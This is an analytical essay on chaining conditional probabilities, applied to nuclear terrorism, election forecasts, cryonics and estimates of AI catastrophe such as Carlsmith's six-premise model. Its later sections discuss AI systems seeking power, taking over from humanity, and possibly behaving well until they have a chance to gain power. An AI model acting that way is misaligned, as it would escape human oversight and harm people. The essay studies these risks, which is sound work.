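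Lists of individual cases show the change more clearly. Stanev and Fetter's *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* counts 21 seizures between 1992 and 2015, totaling 19.72 kilograms. All seven seizures of more than a kilogram came before 2006, and only two of the 21 came after February of that year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's annual reviews cover some later years, and report no incidents involving weapons-usable material in 2016 and a loss of 1.4 grams of HEU in 2017.

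Fewer seizures could mean that less material is on the market, that smugglers have improved, or that the police are looking less hard. The number that exists is the number seized divided by the rate of detection, which is unknown.

Stanev and Fetter show how much depends on that rate. If r is the amount seized and x the amount still missing, the share recovered is r / (r + x). Treating every possible share as equally likely gives a simple formula for the chance that less than some amount X is missing:

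P(x < X) = X / (X + r)

With 20 kilograms seized, there is an even chance that less than 20 kilograms is still missing. The article prints 120 kilograms as the figure for a 90 percent chance, but its formula gives 180. When Stanev and Fetter instead used recovery rates from the markets in drugs, ivory, guns and stolen art, the even-chance figure rose to 65 to 95 kilograms. Their overall estimate is 90 to 250 kilograms, which they describe as very uncertain.

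Even if we knew exactly how much material was missing, we could not test Bunn's 20 percent chance that a black-market purchase succeeds, because that also depends on the deal. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported that investigators hoped to catch the thieves and the buyers but had so far seen only middlemen. An American intelligence official told its reporters that a cache of weapons-grade material had probably been outside official control since the mid-1990s. If so, terrorists had not made a bomb from it in about two decades. Mueller could take this as evidence that the market works badly, while Bunn could reply that the material is still for sale.

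### Places to steal from

Allison counts 52 states with weapons-usable material in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016. He cites Ukraine to show why the decline matters. Its government announced in 2012 that the last of this material had left the country, two years before Russia seized Crimea and armed groups took over government buildings in the east.

These figures can't be put directly into Bunn's model, because the risk there depends much less on the number of sites than on how weak the weakest ones are. Removing material from poorly guarded reactors should therefore have helped. It resembles his hypothetical security upgrades, which he assumed would make thefts half as likely to succeed, lowering the ten-year risk to 14 percent. But nobody has measured whether the removals had that effect. Outsiders can count reactors and inspect regulations, but they can't see how well a site would withstand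 a determined thief.

The National Academies warned in 2024 of a possible reversal of the progress made since the Cold War, as Russia stopped being a partner in nuclear security and civil nuclear power spread to countries with little experience of guarding it. Their committee did not foresee an imminent attack and called nuclear terrorism a low-probability threat, but said the number and types of groups that might want a nuclear or radiological device were probably growing. Mueller and Bunn could both agree that the probability is low, because the word could describe a risk of 3 percent a year or one in a billion.

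Experts had not come to agree by then either. In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at the RAND Corporation, argued that the threat was overblown, while John Lauder, a former CIA official, argued that it was growing.

### The stages nobody has reached

No known group has had enough material to build a bomb, so there is no record of how often groups succeed at building or delivering one. The support for Bunn's estimates of 40 percent for building and 70 percent for delivery, and for Mueller's guesses for the same barriers, has therefore not changed since 2006.

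Bunn and Mueller disagree most about the later stages, building and delivering the bomb. If terrorists have a one-in-three chance of overcoming each of Mueller's barriers, Bunn's combined 28 percent for those stages is about 446,000 times Mueller's figure. On the same assumption, Bunn's 30 percent for obtaining material through insiders is 73 times Mueller's. Another twenty years of evidence about thefts and attempts could therefore improve the estimates for the early stages and still leave most of the gap.

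### If AI made building easier

The record also comes mostly from years when plotters had no capable AI systems to consult. The National Academies list AI among the emerging risks that governments need to manage. Much of their concern is about false information that could confuse the public after an attack. They also suggest that AI could help authorities detect radioactive material in transit. They do not estimate how much AI might help a group build a bomb.

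Bunn's model can at least show what such help would do to the total. The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate of what any AI system can do. Suppose that AI raised the chance of building a working bomb from 40 to 60 percent and changed nothing else:

Per attempt: 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.084

Over ten years: 1 − 0.916^6 = 0.41

The ten-year risk rises from 29 to 41 percent. If every group that obtained the material could build a bomb, it would be about 60 percent. Changing this step alone could not raise the risk further, because four out of five attempts would still fail to obtain a weapon or material.

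Guarding the material would therefore still be effective. With Bunn's security upgrades, a 60 percent chance of building a bomb gives a ten-year risk of 20 percent, lower than his original 29 percent. Even if building one were certain to succeed, the risk would be only 32 percent.

AI might also affect the number of attempts, since groups are more willing to try when they expect to succeed. If the better odds of building a bomb also doubled the attempts to twelve in a decade, the risk would be 65 percent. Groups might also make twelve attempts because they overestimated how much AI could help them. The chance of success at the building step would then stay at 40 percent, and the risk would be 50 percent.

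The same help would hardly matter on Mueller's figures. Only three of his twenty barriers concern construction, and removing all three would improve the plotters' odds from one in 3.5 billion to one in 129 million.

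## Is multiplying many stages a fallacy?

Yudkowsky, writing outside nuclear policy, calls Mueller's kind of calculation the multiple-stage fallacy. In his description, a writer lists the stages on the way to some outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them, which produces a small number. His main example is a forecast about an American election.

### Trump's six stages of doom

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. By Yudkowsky's account, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through, from the early free-for-all among the candidates to the party convention, and gave him a 50 percent chance at each:

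(1/2)^6 = 1/64 = 1.6 percent

By mid-March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. At 50 percent each, the remaining two gave him a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put it at 74 percent. That month Darrow (2016), in *Donald Trump's Success Stumps Analytics Whiz Nate Silver*, reported that Silver found Trump's staying power hard to explain. Trump won the nomination in July.

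This is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. Trump's win was only about three times as likely under the markets' figure as under Silver's. Also, the 25 percent was an average over all the ways Trump might have passed four stages. If a quarter of those ways were easy victories that left him with a 74 percent chance, and the rest were narrow escapes that left him with 9 percent, the average would still be 25. Traders in March knew which kind had happened, which Silver didn't know in August.

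The first four stages lowered the forecast more than the last two did. Replacing the last two with the markets' 74 percent still gives only 1/16 × 0.74, or 4.6 percent. Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure in 2015 might not have been crazy, but objects to the specific reasoning behind it. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* instead criticises Silver's site for committing itself to the six-stage theory and sticking with it. By its account, an observer could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016.

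### Yudkowsky's three charges

Yudkowsky mainly objects that people estimate the later stages without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. He suspects that Silver judged the late stages by picturing Trump as he looked in August, not as he would look after two months of winning primaries. People may make this mistake even when they know the rule, because they revise their views less when they imagine a surprise than when one happens.

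He also says people avoid assigning probabilities near 1. The markets' 74 percent for the last two stages implied roughly 90 percent for one and 80 percent for the other. Without a market to support them, those numbers would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who have learned that things people feel 90 percent sure of happen less than nine times in ten. But anyone who refuses to use such numbers can "drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero" by adding stages, and a sceptic who wants a low estimate will be tempted to add them.

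One reader replied that overconfidence worried him much more than underconfidence. But here, being underconfident that each stage will succeed makes people overconfident that the whole sequence will fail.

The remaining criticism is that a list of stages can leave out other routes to the same outcome, so not every listed stage has to happen. Yudkowsky does not think this mattered much in Silver's case.

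### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism, "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was of an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman. Kaufman was deciding whether to sign up for cryonics, in which a company freezes people after death in the hope that somebody can revive them later. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), he listed about thirty things that could go wrong, from botched paperwork to the collapse of society, and multiplied the chances of avoiding each. He would pay the $300 a year only if the chance of revival was at least 1 in 33.

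Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answers the charges in turn. He had conditioned every probability on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going bankrupt assumed that society had not collapsed. He left out other routes to success because he thought them negligible, and put the chance of physical revival, as opposed to a computer simulation of the person, below 0.1 percent. He admits that his first version had so many entries for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75 percent chance of failure, an error he later corrected. As for motive, he wanted cryonics to work, and had set his threshold before he built the model.

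He concedes that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and take into account what they would imply. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives the example of Kaufman's cryonics estimate, which implied only about a 3 percent chance that a customer would be properly frozen and stay frozen. If that did happen, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make nearly all the later problems less likely, such as nobody developing the technology for revival. Kaufman's footnote shows that he meant to condition each probability on the earlier steps succeeding, but not that he did it well enough.

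Another of Kaufman's posts, *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, shows that multiplying many steps need not produce a tiny probability. Six people, including Kaufman, answered the same questions, and their estimates of the chance of success ranged from 65 percent down to Kaufman's 1 in 1,500. Kaufman differed most from the others on whether current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain. He put the chance that they don't at 95 percent, while the most optimistic respondent put it at zero. Substituting zero for his answer would have raised his overall estimate to 1 in 75.

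Kaufman also defends the method in general. Businesses use it to predict what share of potential customers will buy, by estimating how many get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share. It is a good example, but a firm can count the customers who reach each step and those who go on to the next, and so calculate the conditional probabilities directly. No one has such counts for cryonics or nuclear plots.

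### What is the fallacy?

The chain rule always holds, so an estimate can only be wrong if its inputs are wrong or if it treats a step as necessary when it isn't. A reader of Yudkowsky's post therefore asked whether "fallacy" meant dividing an event into stages or making the mistakes he lists. The distinction matters because critics can use the name to dismiss an estimate for having many stages, without showing that any of its numbers is wrong, which is roughly what happened to Kaufman.

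Beyond his three charges, Yudkowsky advises people not to reason this way at all. The charges don't justify that advice unless judging the whole outcome directly is more reliable, and in the marble experiments people who did that made large errors in the other direction. His two examples don't justify it either, because Silver's forecast is a single case and nobody yet knows whether cryonics works.

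### Which error does the most damage?

Later writers, many of them arguing about the risk from AI, disagree about which of the three errors matters most. The route a list covers is frequently the main one, and adding another that is no likelier can at most double the total, although people often complain about such omissions. Underestimating every step can be much worse, because the errors compound. Even with only six stages, estimating each at 50 percent when it should be 60 makes the product about a third of what it should be.

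Some blame these underestimates mainly on poor conditioning, meaning that forecasters don't adjust each stage's probability enough for success at the earlier ones. Somebody who expected Trump to fail at each of the first four stages, and saw him pass them all, has learned about their own judgement as well as about Trump. The people who expected him to succeed have been right four times, so their opinion on the fifth stage deserves more weight, even if that stage has little in common with the others.

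Suppose that in 2015 a forecaster had put 90 percent weight on Silver's view, with a 50 percent chance at every stage, and 10 percent on a rival view with a 90 percent chance at every stage. The forecast for all six stages would have been

0.9 × 0.5^6 + 0.1 × 0.9^6 = 6.7 percent

After four successes, the rival view would have been slightly more likely than Silver's, and the chance of passing the last two stages would have been 55 percent. So a little doubt in 2015 would have quadrupled the original forecast and removed most of the conflict with the markets.

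Others think the reluctance to use extreme numbers explains more. It can distort an estimate even when the analyst conditions carefully, and its effect depends heavily on the length of the list. Suppose an analyst never gives any step less than 20 percent or more than 80:

| Number of steps | Lowest possible product | Highest possible product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 51 percent |
| 6 | 1 in 15,625 | 26 percent |
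| 20 | 1 in 95 trillion | 1.2 percent |

The ranges for three steps and twenty steps barely overlap. Regardless of what they know about terrorism, an analyst with this habit will estimate at least 0.8 percent per attempt using Bunn's three stages and at most 1.2 percent using Mueller's twenty barriers.

Nobody seems to have settled the dispute with data. That would take a large collection of multi-stage forecasts with known outcomes, and the participants mostly argue from a few examples.

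### The mirror-image error

The same habits can make an outcome look nearly certain. If an analyst lists twenty independent ways in which something could happen and gives each a modest 10 percent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9^20 = 88 percent

If each of the twenty ways has a true probability of 2 percent and they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 33 percent. People who dislike very small numbers will overestimate each probability, and a motivated pessimist can always think of more ways. But if all twenty need the same condition, and that condition holds 30 percent of the time, the total can't exceed 30 percent.

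This error is harder to catch because people rarely do the calculation. They say that a danger is disjunctive and leave readers to conclude that it is likely, so critics have no numbers to dispute.

### The charges against Mueller's list

The criticism that Mueller doesn't condition each step on the earlier ones is largely right. He uses the same probability for the twentieth barrier as for the first, which ignores what nineteen successes would show about the group. His essay in Issues in Science and Technology does consider how a successful theft would work against the plotters, by setting off a pursuit and offers of reward money, but not what sort of group could have bribed the right insiders and escaped with the material.

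Critics could also accuse Mueller of avoiding high probabilities, since he never calculates with a figure above 50 percent, even though he allows that a couple of barriers might be easier than that. Giving two barriers 95 percent and leaving the rest at one in three raises the odds of success from one in 3.5 billion to one in 429 million. Giving ten barriers 95 percent raises them to one in 99,000. But Mueller's avoidance of high probabilities doesn't show that any barrier really is easy. He can answer that he chose middling numbers to be generous, and that the true ones are close to 0. He also doesn't seem to have padded his list, because he left some barriers whole that he could have split.

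Omitted routes usually matter little, but they become important when the listed route is as unlikely as Mueller's. On his one-in-three odds, a gift from a state would add as much risk as the route in his table if it happened in just one attempt in 14 million. In a later chapter for the Cato Institute, Mueller responds to such worries by adding more conditions. He argues that even if a nuclear state collapsed, thieves would need perfect cooperation from insiders and a series of hasty decisions that all worked out, but he does not estimate how likely any of this is.

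Plotters may also have more than one way past a single barrier. Downes and Hobbs object that event trees put a plot's events in a fixed order, whereas limited evidence suggests that terrorist groups do not work through plans linearly. In Mueller's multiplication, one failure anywhere ends the attempt. If a group could try each barrier twice, with an independent one-in-three chance each time, it would pass each barrier 5/9 of the time, and its overall chance of success would be one in 127,000. This overstates the group's chances, since a failure that leads to arrest allows no second try. No correction is needed if Mueller's one in three already covers every method and retry, but he doesn't say that it does.

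### The charges against Bunn's model

Bunn's estimate of the chance that a group builds a bomb is already conditional on acquisition, but he doesn't adjust it for how the group got the weapon or material. His example uses 40 percent both after an open assault, which might set off an intense search, and after a gift from a state, which might be a finished weapon.

The effect on his total is small. Halving the chance of building a bomb after an outsider theft lowers the ten-year figure from 29 to 27 percent. Assuming that states always hand over working weapons raises it to 31 percent. Making both changes leaves it at 29 percent.

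A reluctance to use extreme numbers could have made Bunn's estimate too high, because multiplying a few middling numbers can't give a small product. If the true chance of building a bomb were 5 percent, as someone impressed by the Swiss physicists' doubts might well estimate, the ten-year risk would be about 4 percent. The same reluctance could also have made the estimate too low. If the true chances of building and delivering a bomb were 60 and 90 percent, instead of his 40 and 70, the ten-year risk would be 50 percent.

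The objection that multiplying stages ignores other routes is weak against Bunn's model, which includes four. Bunn does exclude some possibilities by assumption. For example, he leaves out a state selling material to black-market middlemen without controlling who buys it from them, because he considers this too unlikely to pursue. Adding this route would not necessarily raise the total risk, because any attempts that used it would no longer use one of the other four.

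For the same reason, listing more routes can't easily produce the opposite error. The routes' shares must add up to 1, so the chance of acquisition can never exceed the chance on the best route, however many an analyst lists. Counting more groups could produce it. Ten groups as capable and active as Bunn's two would make thirty attempts in a decade, and the risk would be 82 percent. Bunn addresses this in another note, saying that counting the more capable jihadi groups separately from al-Qaeda would not drastically increase the risk, because the minor groups would have very little chance of success. If each attempt by the eight extra groups were a tenth as likely to succeed as one by the original two, the ten-year risk would be 38 percent.

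### Checks for both sides

An easy way to test a staged estimate, which its critics and defenders could both accept, is to stop partway through the list and work out what the remaining numbers imply. Silver's numbers implied that Trump, after winning the early primaries, would still lose three times out of four. Mueller's one-in-three chance per step implies that a group halfway through his list, with the material already across a border, has one chance in 59,049 of finishing. Bunn's numbers imply that 28 percent of groups with a weapon or enough material would go on to explode a bomb. An analyst who finds the implied figure hard to believe should change the inputs.

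Before estimating the next probability, the analyst can also write down the most likely explanation for the successes so far. "The group has a senior insider and plenty of money" leads to a different estimate from "the group got lucky twice". This won't fully solve the problem that Kaufman concedes, but it lets others see whether the analyst has tried to address it.

It also helps to ask which steps are nearly certain and which are nearly impossible, since an honest list of twenty items will probably contain some of each. The analyst can then look for ways around each step and for conditions that all the alternatives share. Looking for ways around steps guards against a product that is too small, and looking for shared conditions guards against a long list of dangers making disaster seem unavoidable.

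Kaufman's advance threshold is also worth copying. Before anyone estimates the risk, a government could state what level would change its spending. That would leave less room to keep adding stages or routes to get a preferred answer.

None of these checks shows whether staged estimates are accurate on average. To find out, researchers could collect old staged estimates about questions that have since been settled, such as elections and engineering projects, and compare them with direct estimates of the same outcomes. In 2016, Kaufman asked for more examples of this kind, both successes and failures.

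## How has the probability of AI catastrophe been split into steps?

Researchers have used the same method to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity, which is another event with no past cases. The best-known estimate comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides the danger into six premises about the years up to 2070. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it:

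| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research or persuasion), makes plans, and understands what it could gain from power | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 21 percent |
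| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

The third premise concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Carlsmith expects perfect alignment to be very difficult, but he puts the premise at only 40 percent because a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and because he expects testing to catch many faults before release. He also puts the fifth premise at 40 percent, because a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control, and because he thinks smaller disasters might prompt governments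 to act.

He warns readers not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also calls the product a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two to account for that.

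In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new probabilities for the premises. If he had changed only the fifth premise, he would have had to raise its probability from 40 to at least 78 percent.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Twelve reviewers published their own probabilities. Their totals ran from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, with a median of about 3. In 2023, 21 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) answered the same questions. The table compares Carlsmith with their medians and with two reviewers near the extremes, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad:

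| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is feasible | 65 percent | 80 percent | 77 percent | 75 percent |
| Strong incentives | 80 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent | 20 percent |
| Alignment is much harder | 40 percent | 58 percent | 75 percent | 0.1 percent |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 25 percent | 90 percent | 30 percent |
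| Humanity loses power | 40 percent | 5 percent | 95 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 40 percent | 98 percent | 98 percent |
| Product of the six | 5.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 44 percent | 0.00002 percent |
| Total they gave | 5 percent | 1 percent | 65 percent | 0.00002 percent |

Compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters thought the first three premises were twice as likely to all be true, but that the rest were far less likely. If the first three are true, Carlsmith's estimates imply a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and theirs imply 0.5 percent. Even if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, the superforecasters' medians imply only a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. Anyone who finds that too low has a reason to doubt the 1 percent total.

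That total is also five times the product of their six medians. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the median of several people's products can differ from the product of their medians. But Kokotajlo's 65 percent is also well above the product of his own step probabilities, and he was one of the reviewers who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

Thorstad's total is tiny mainly because he doubts that AI systems would tend to seek power at all and that people could lose power permanently. With Carlsmith's figures for those two steps, Thorstad's total would be 0.7 percent, about 32,000 times higher. His total is also so small that the chance of an error in his argument matters. If he gave himself a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case was Carlsmith's original 5 percent, the total would be about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 4.5 million.

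An anonymous computer scientist reached a total below 0.001 percent, again mostly by giving almost no chance to the last two premises, though this reviewer may have misread the final one. The remaining reviewers disagreed most about when powerful AI would become feasible, with answers from 10 to 90 percent, and about the trillion dollars of damage, from 10 to 95 percent.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only a little towards the superforecasters'. He did not find their written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how much their records on short-term questions should count in forecasting 2070.

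### Are the six premises too many?

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought 5 percent was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix: powerful AI is feasible, alignment is much harder, and the resulting systems cause a catastrophe. Soares gave these premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent.

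Soares suspected that Carlsmith's answer came from the number of premises in his list. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near one half, so n premises multiply to about 1 in 2^n. That is 1.6 percent for six premises and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them. Soares then tried the six premises himself and got 69 percent instead of 77, even though he was on guard against this effect.

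Carlsmith's numbers don't show the effect, however. He gave the three premises 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent, slightly less than the long version's result. This is fairly weak evidence in his favour, because he already knew that result and used one version to check the other.

Soares also thought the premises were more correlated than Carlsmith's numbers reflected. Carlsmith agreed that they might share causes, such as very rapid progress in AI or general incompetence in governments, and for this reason he was considering a higher number for the fifth premise. But he saw little connection between, for example, when powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to align.

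How much could correlation add? Suppose Carlsmith's 65 and 40 percent for the fourth and fifth premises were averages over two equally likely worlds. In a competent world they are 45 and 15 percent, and in an incompetent one 85 and 65. The chance that both come true is then

(0.45 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.65) / 2 = 31 percent

instead of 26, and the total rises from 5.1 to 6.1 percent. Even if all six numbers were plain averages and the premises overlapped as much as possible, the total could not exceed 40 percent, the lowest of the six. So correlation can't turn Carlsmith's numbers into 77 percent. Soares needs different numbers.

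Soares thinks few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone, so the world may never get a warning on that scale. If it did, he would expect people to waste it, as he thinks they wasted the warning from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and still provoked strong public reactions. He could imagine research bans and even threats of war if an AI system tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people. Soares accepted that this might be enough, but thought such a near miss very unlikely.

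Their remaining disagreement is about which outcome needs several things to go right. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* treats catastrophe as conjunctive, so humanity is safe if any one premise fails. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry on a forum, contrasts this with Soares's view that any of several conditions could bring catastrophe. Soares illustrates his view with a list for survival: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and is competent. At 50, 75 and 60 percent, humanity would have a 22.5 percent chance of surviving. (These are examples, not his own estimates.)

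Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether survival really requires all three, and he thought it clearly might not. If humanity survives for certain with all three and has a 30 percent chance otherwise, the chance of survival is

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 = 46 percent

He thought some arguments are conjunctive and should be broken into parts, such as a forecast that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Doing this well means finding the parts an outcome really needs and making any shared cause a separate premise. He doubted that most of the risk came from routes outside his six premises, since almost any scenario in which AI takes power includes enormous damage and a loss of human control.

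This seems right about the last three premises, which are more like stages of the catastrophe than causes of it. It is weaker for the second and third, because researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, or people might release a badly aligned system by accident even though a safe one was easy to build. Carlsmith mentions such cases himself.

### Distributions instead of single numbers

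In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, applied the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* to Carlsmith's model. He changed the question slightly. He assumed that somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, and asked for the chance that it escapes control and causes a catastrophe, with no deadline. He also added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately use AI to destroy humanity.

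Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Their average answers for the six steps were 97, 73, 63, 85, 57 and 87 percent, which multiply to 18.7 percent. When he asked them directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2 percent. The product is only about a fifth lower, which suggests that splitting the risk into six steps does not distort people's judgements very badly. The respondents answered both kinds of question in one survey, though, so some may have adjusted their answers to agree.

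He then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplied the answers. The risk was below 3 percent in about half of the simulations and 50 percent or more in about one in twenty. His headline figure, a geometric mean, was 1.6 percent.

Many of the results are low because a low estimate for any one step makes the whole product low. For example, four steps at 60 percent and a fifth at 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and a sixth step can't raise that even at 100 percent.

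The 1.6 percent figure is a poor estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent. The overall chance of catastrophe is then the plain average, 25 percent, but Bates's type of average, which works with odds, gives 9 percent. His method can be sensible for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, but expected losses depend on the plain average, as they did for nuclear terrorism. In the simulation, the plain average should be close to the original 18.7 percent because the computer drew each answer independently. Bates puts it at perhaps 15 percent. He concedes that the choice of average is open to argument and cares more about the spread.

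The spread is also flawed because people's answers to different questions are related. Among Carlsmith's reviewers other than Thorstad, the six who gave the first premise at least 55 percent all gave the third at least 50 percent, and the three who gave the first 30 percent or less gave the third at most 40 percent. (The other two did not answer both questions separately.) A simulation that mixes answers at random doesn't account for this, so it creates combinations that nobody believes.

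An invented example shows how much correlation between the steps could matter. Suppose that at each of six steps, a tenth of the answers are 1 percent and the rest are 80 percent. If the computer draws the answers independently, 47 percent of simulations include at least one 1 percent answer, and the average risk is 14 percent. If the same tenth of people gave all the low answers and the computer kept each person's answers together, only 10 percent of simulations would include low answers, and the average risk would be 24 percent. Bates admits that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated.

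The simulated results are recombined opinions, though Bates calls them worlds we might live in. How much the forty-two people agree doesn't show whether the risk is high or whether they have judged it correctly. Bates accepts this limitation. He also accepts that the model considers only one AGI, even though containing the first might not mean containing the next. A follow-up essay made a different change to the model's structure, allowing for uncertainty about whether researchers solve alignment before or after the catastrophe would otherwise occur. This lowered the estimated risk by about a third.

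Open Philanthropy awarded "'Dissolving' AI Risk" a third prize of $25,000 in a contest for essays on AI, but warned that its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, entered the same contest with a longer list. They estimated the chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less would exist, and be in wide use, by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI, and both expected stunning progress. Their ten steps were:

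| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60 percent |
| AI learns tasks faster than humans do | 40 percent |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16 percent |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60 percent |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46 percent |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70 percent |
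| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90 percent |
| War does not derail progress | 70 percent |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90 percent |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95 percent |
| All ten | 0.4 percent |

The first five steps already bring the chance down to 1.1 percent. The five possible derailments reduce that by a little less than two thirds.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they answer two of Yudkowsky's three charges. They say they chose steps general enough to cover every realistic route. They also say their probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and some of them do reflect this. For example, they raised the probabilities of regulation and war because they thought AGI would frighten governments, and they expected chip factories to be built much faster.

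Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't really answer the charge about avoiding high probabilities. Their ten numbers have a geometric mean of 58 percent and Carlsmith's six have one of 61 percent, although the two lists describe very different events. With Carlsmith's average, their ten steps would have given 0.7 percent. To reach 10 percent, the bottom of the range that the contest's judges had announced, they would have needed an average of 79 percent.

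It is also doubtful whether the probabilities for the later steps were adjusted enough for the success of the first three, which together had less than a 4 percent chance. If cheap AI that learns faster than people existed, it could help to design robots and chips, so the 60 percent estimate for robots might be much too low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's result can't simply replace Carlsmith's first premise. Their result concerns AI that does nearly every job cheaply, while his premise requires AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power. They themselves point out that a few extraordinary and very expensive systems might be enough for some kinds of catastrophe, and the cost of ordinary work would be irrelevant to those.

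### Which steps can be checked in late 2026?

Carlsmith's first premise is close to settled. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often plan and complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The hardest part to verify is whether they understand what they could gain from power. Readers can check the second premise by looking at what companies build and sell, and companies are clearly selling AI agents.

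Setting both premises to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged raises Carlsmith's original product from 5.1 to 9.9 percent, about the level of his 2022 revision. The same change to the superforecasters' medians gives only 0.3 percent. But the other estimates should change too. Carlsmith chose 40 percent for alignment partly because researchers might have 50 years to work on it, and they will have had far less time if the dangerous systems arrive in the 2020s. Soares also thought humanity's chances would be much better if AGI came after 2070.

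Laboratories can test the third premise only in part. They can observe how their models behave in experiments, but the premise covers every situation the systems will meet in use, and a system might behave well only until it has a good chance of gaining power. The fourth sets a clear threshold of a trillion dollars of damage caused by AI systems seeking power, and no system has come near it. Nobody can check the last two premises before it is too late to benefit from the answer.

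Most of the ten steps to transformative AGI are easier to measure. People can check the price of an hour of AI work, how fast factories are increasing chip production, and whether robots can do a given job. A derailment, however, could still happen at any point until 2043. If the first three steps all came true, the remaining seven would still keep the total probability at 10 percent unless somebody revised them. People who use the list should therefore re-estimate every later step when an early one succeeds, not just cross out the early one.

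### Newer models

Some recent work deals directly with the problem of routes outside the chain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) starts from a catastrophe that AI causes on the scale of civilisation, and asks how likely it is to end in one of three permanent outcomes. It then adds the chance of reaching such an outcome without that catastrophe, for instance through a gradual loss of human control:

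P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent outcome given catastrophe) + P(permanent outcome without catastrophe)

With invented numbers, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 20 percent chance that it becomes permanent multiply to 2 percent. Adding a 3 percent chance of a gradual loss of control brings the total to 5 percent, so the path through catastrophe accounts for less than half of the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* insists that anyone who leaves out the gradual path must explicitly assume that its probability is zero. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, so it excludes a takeover that does less damage on the way.

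*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) comments on a model in which humanity has several layers of protection against AI. Grossi argues that if we have no idea how likely the layers are to fail, disaster is more probable than it first seems, because the layers are not independent. If four layers share a single unknown failure rate, like the unknown pass rate used earlier for Mueller's barriers, the probability that all four fail is 1 in 5. It would be 1 in 16 if the layers were independent and each failed half the time.

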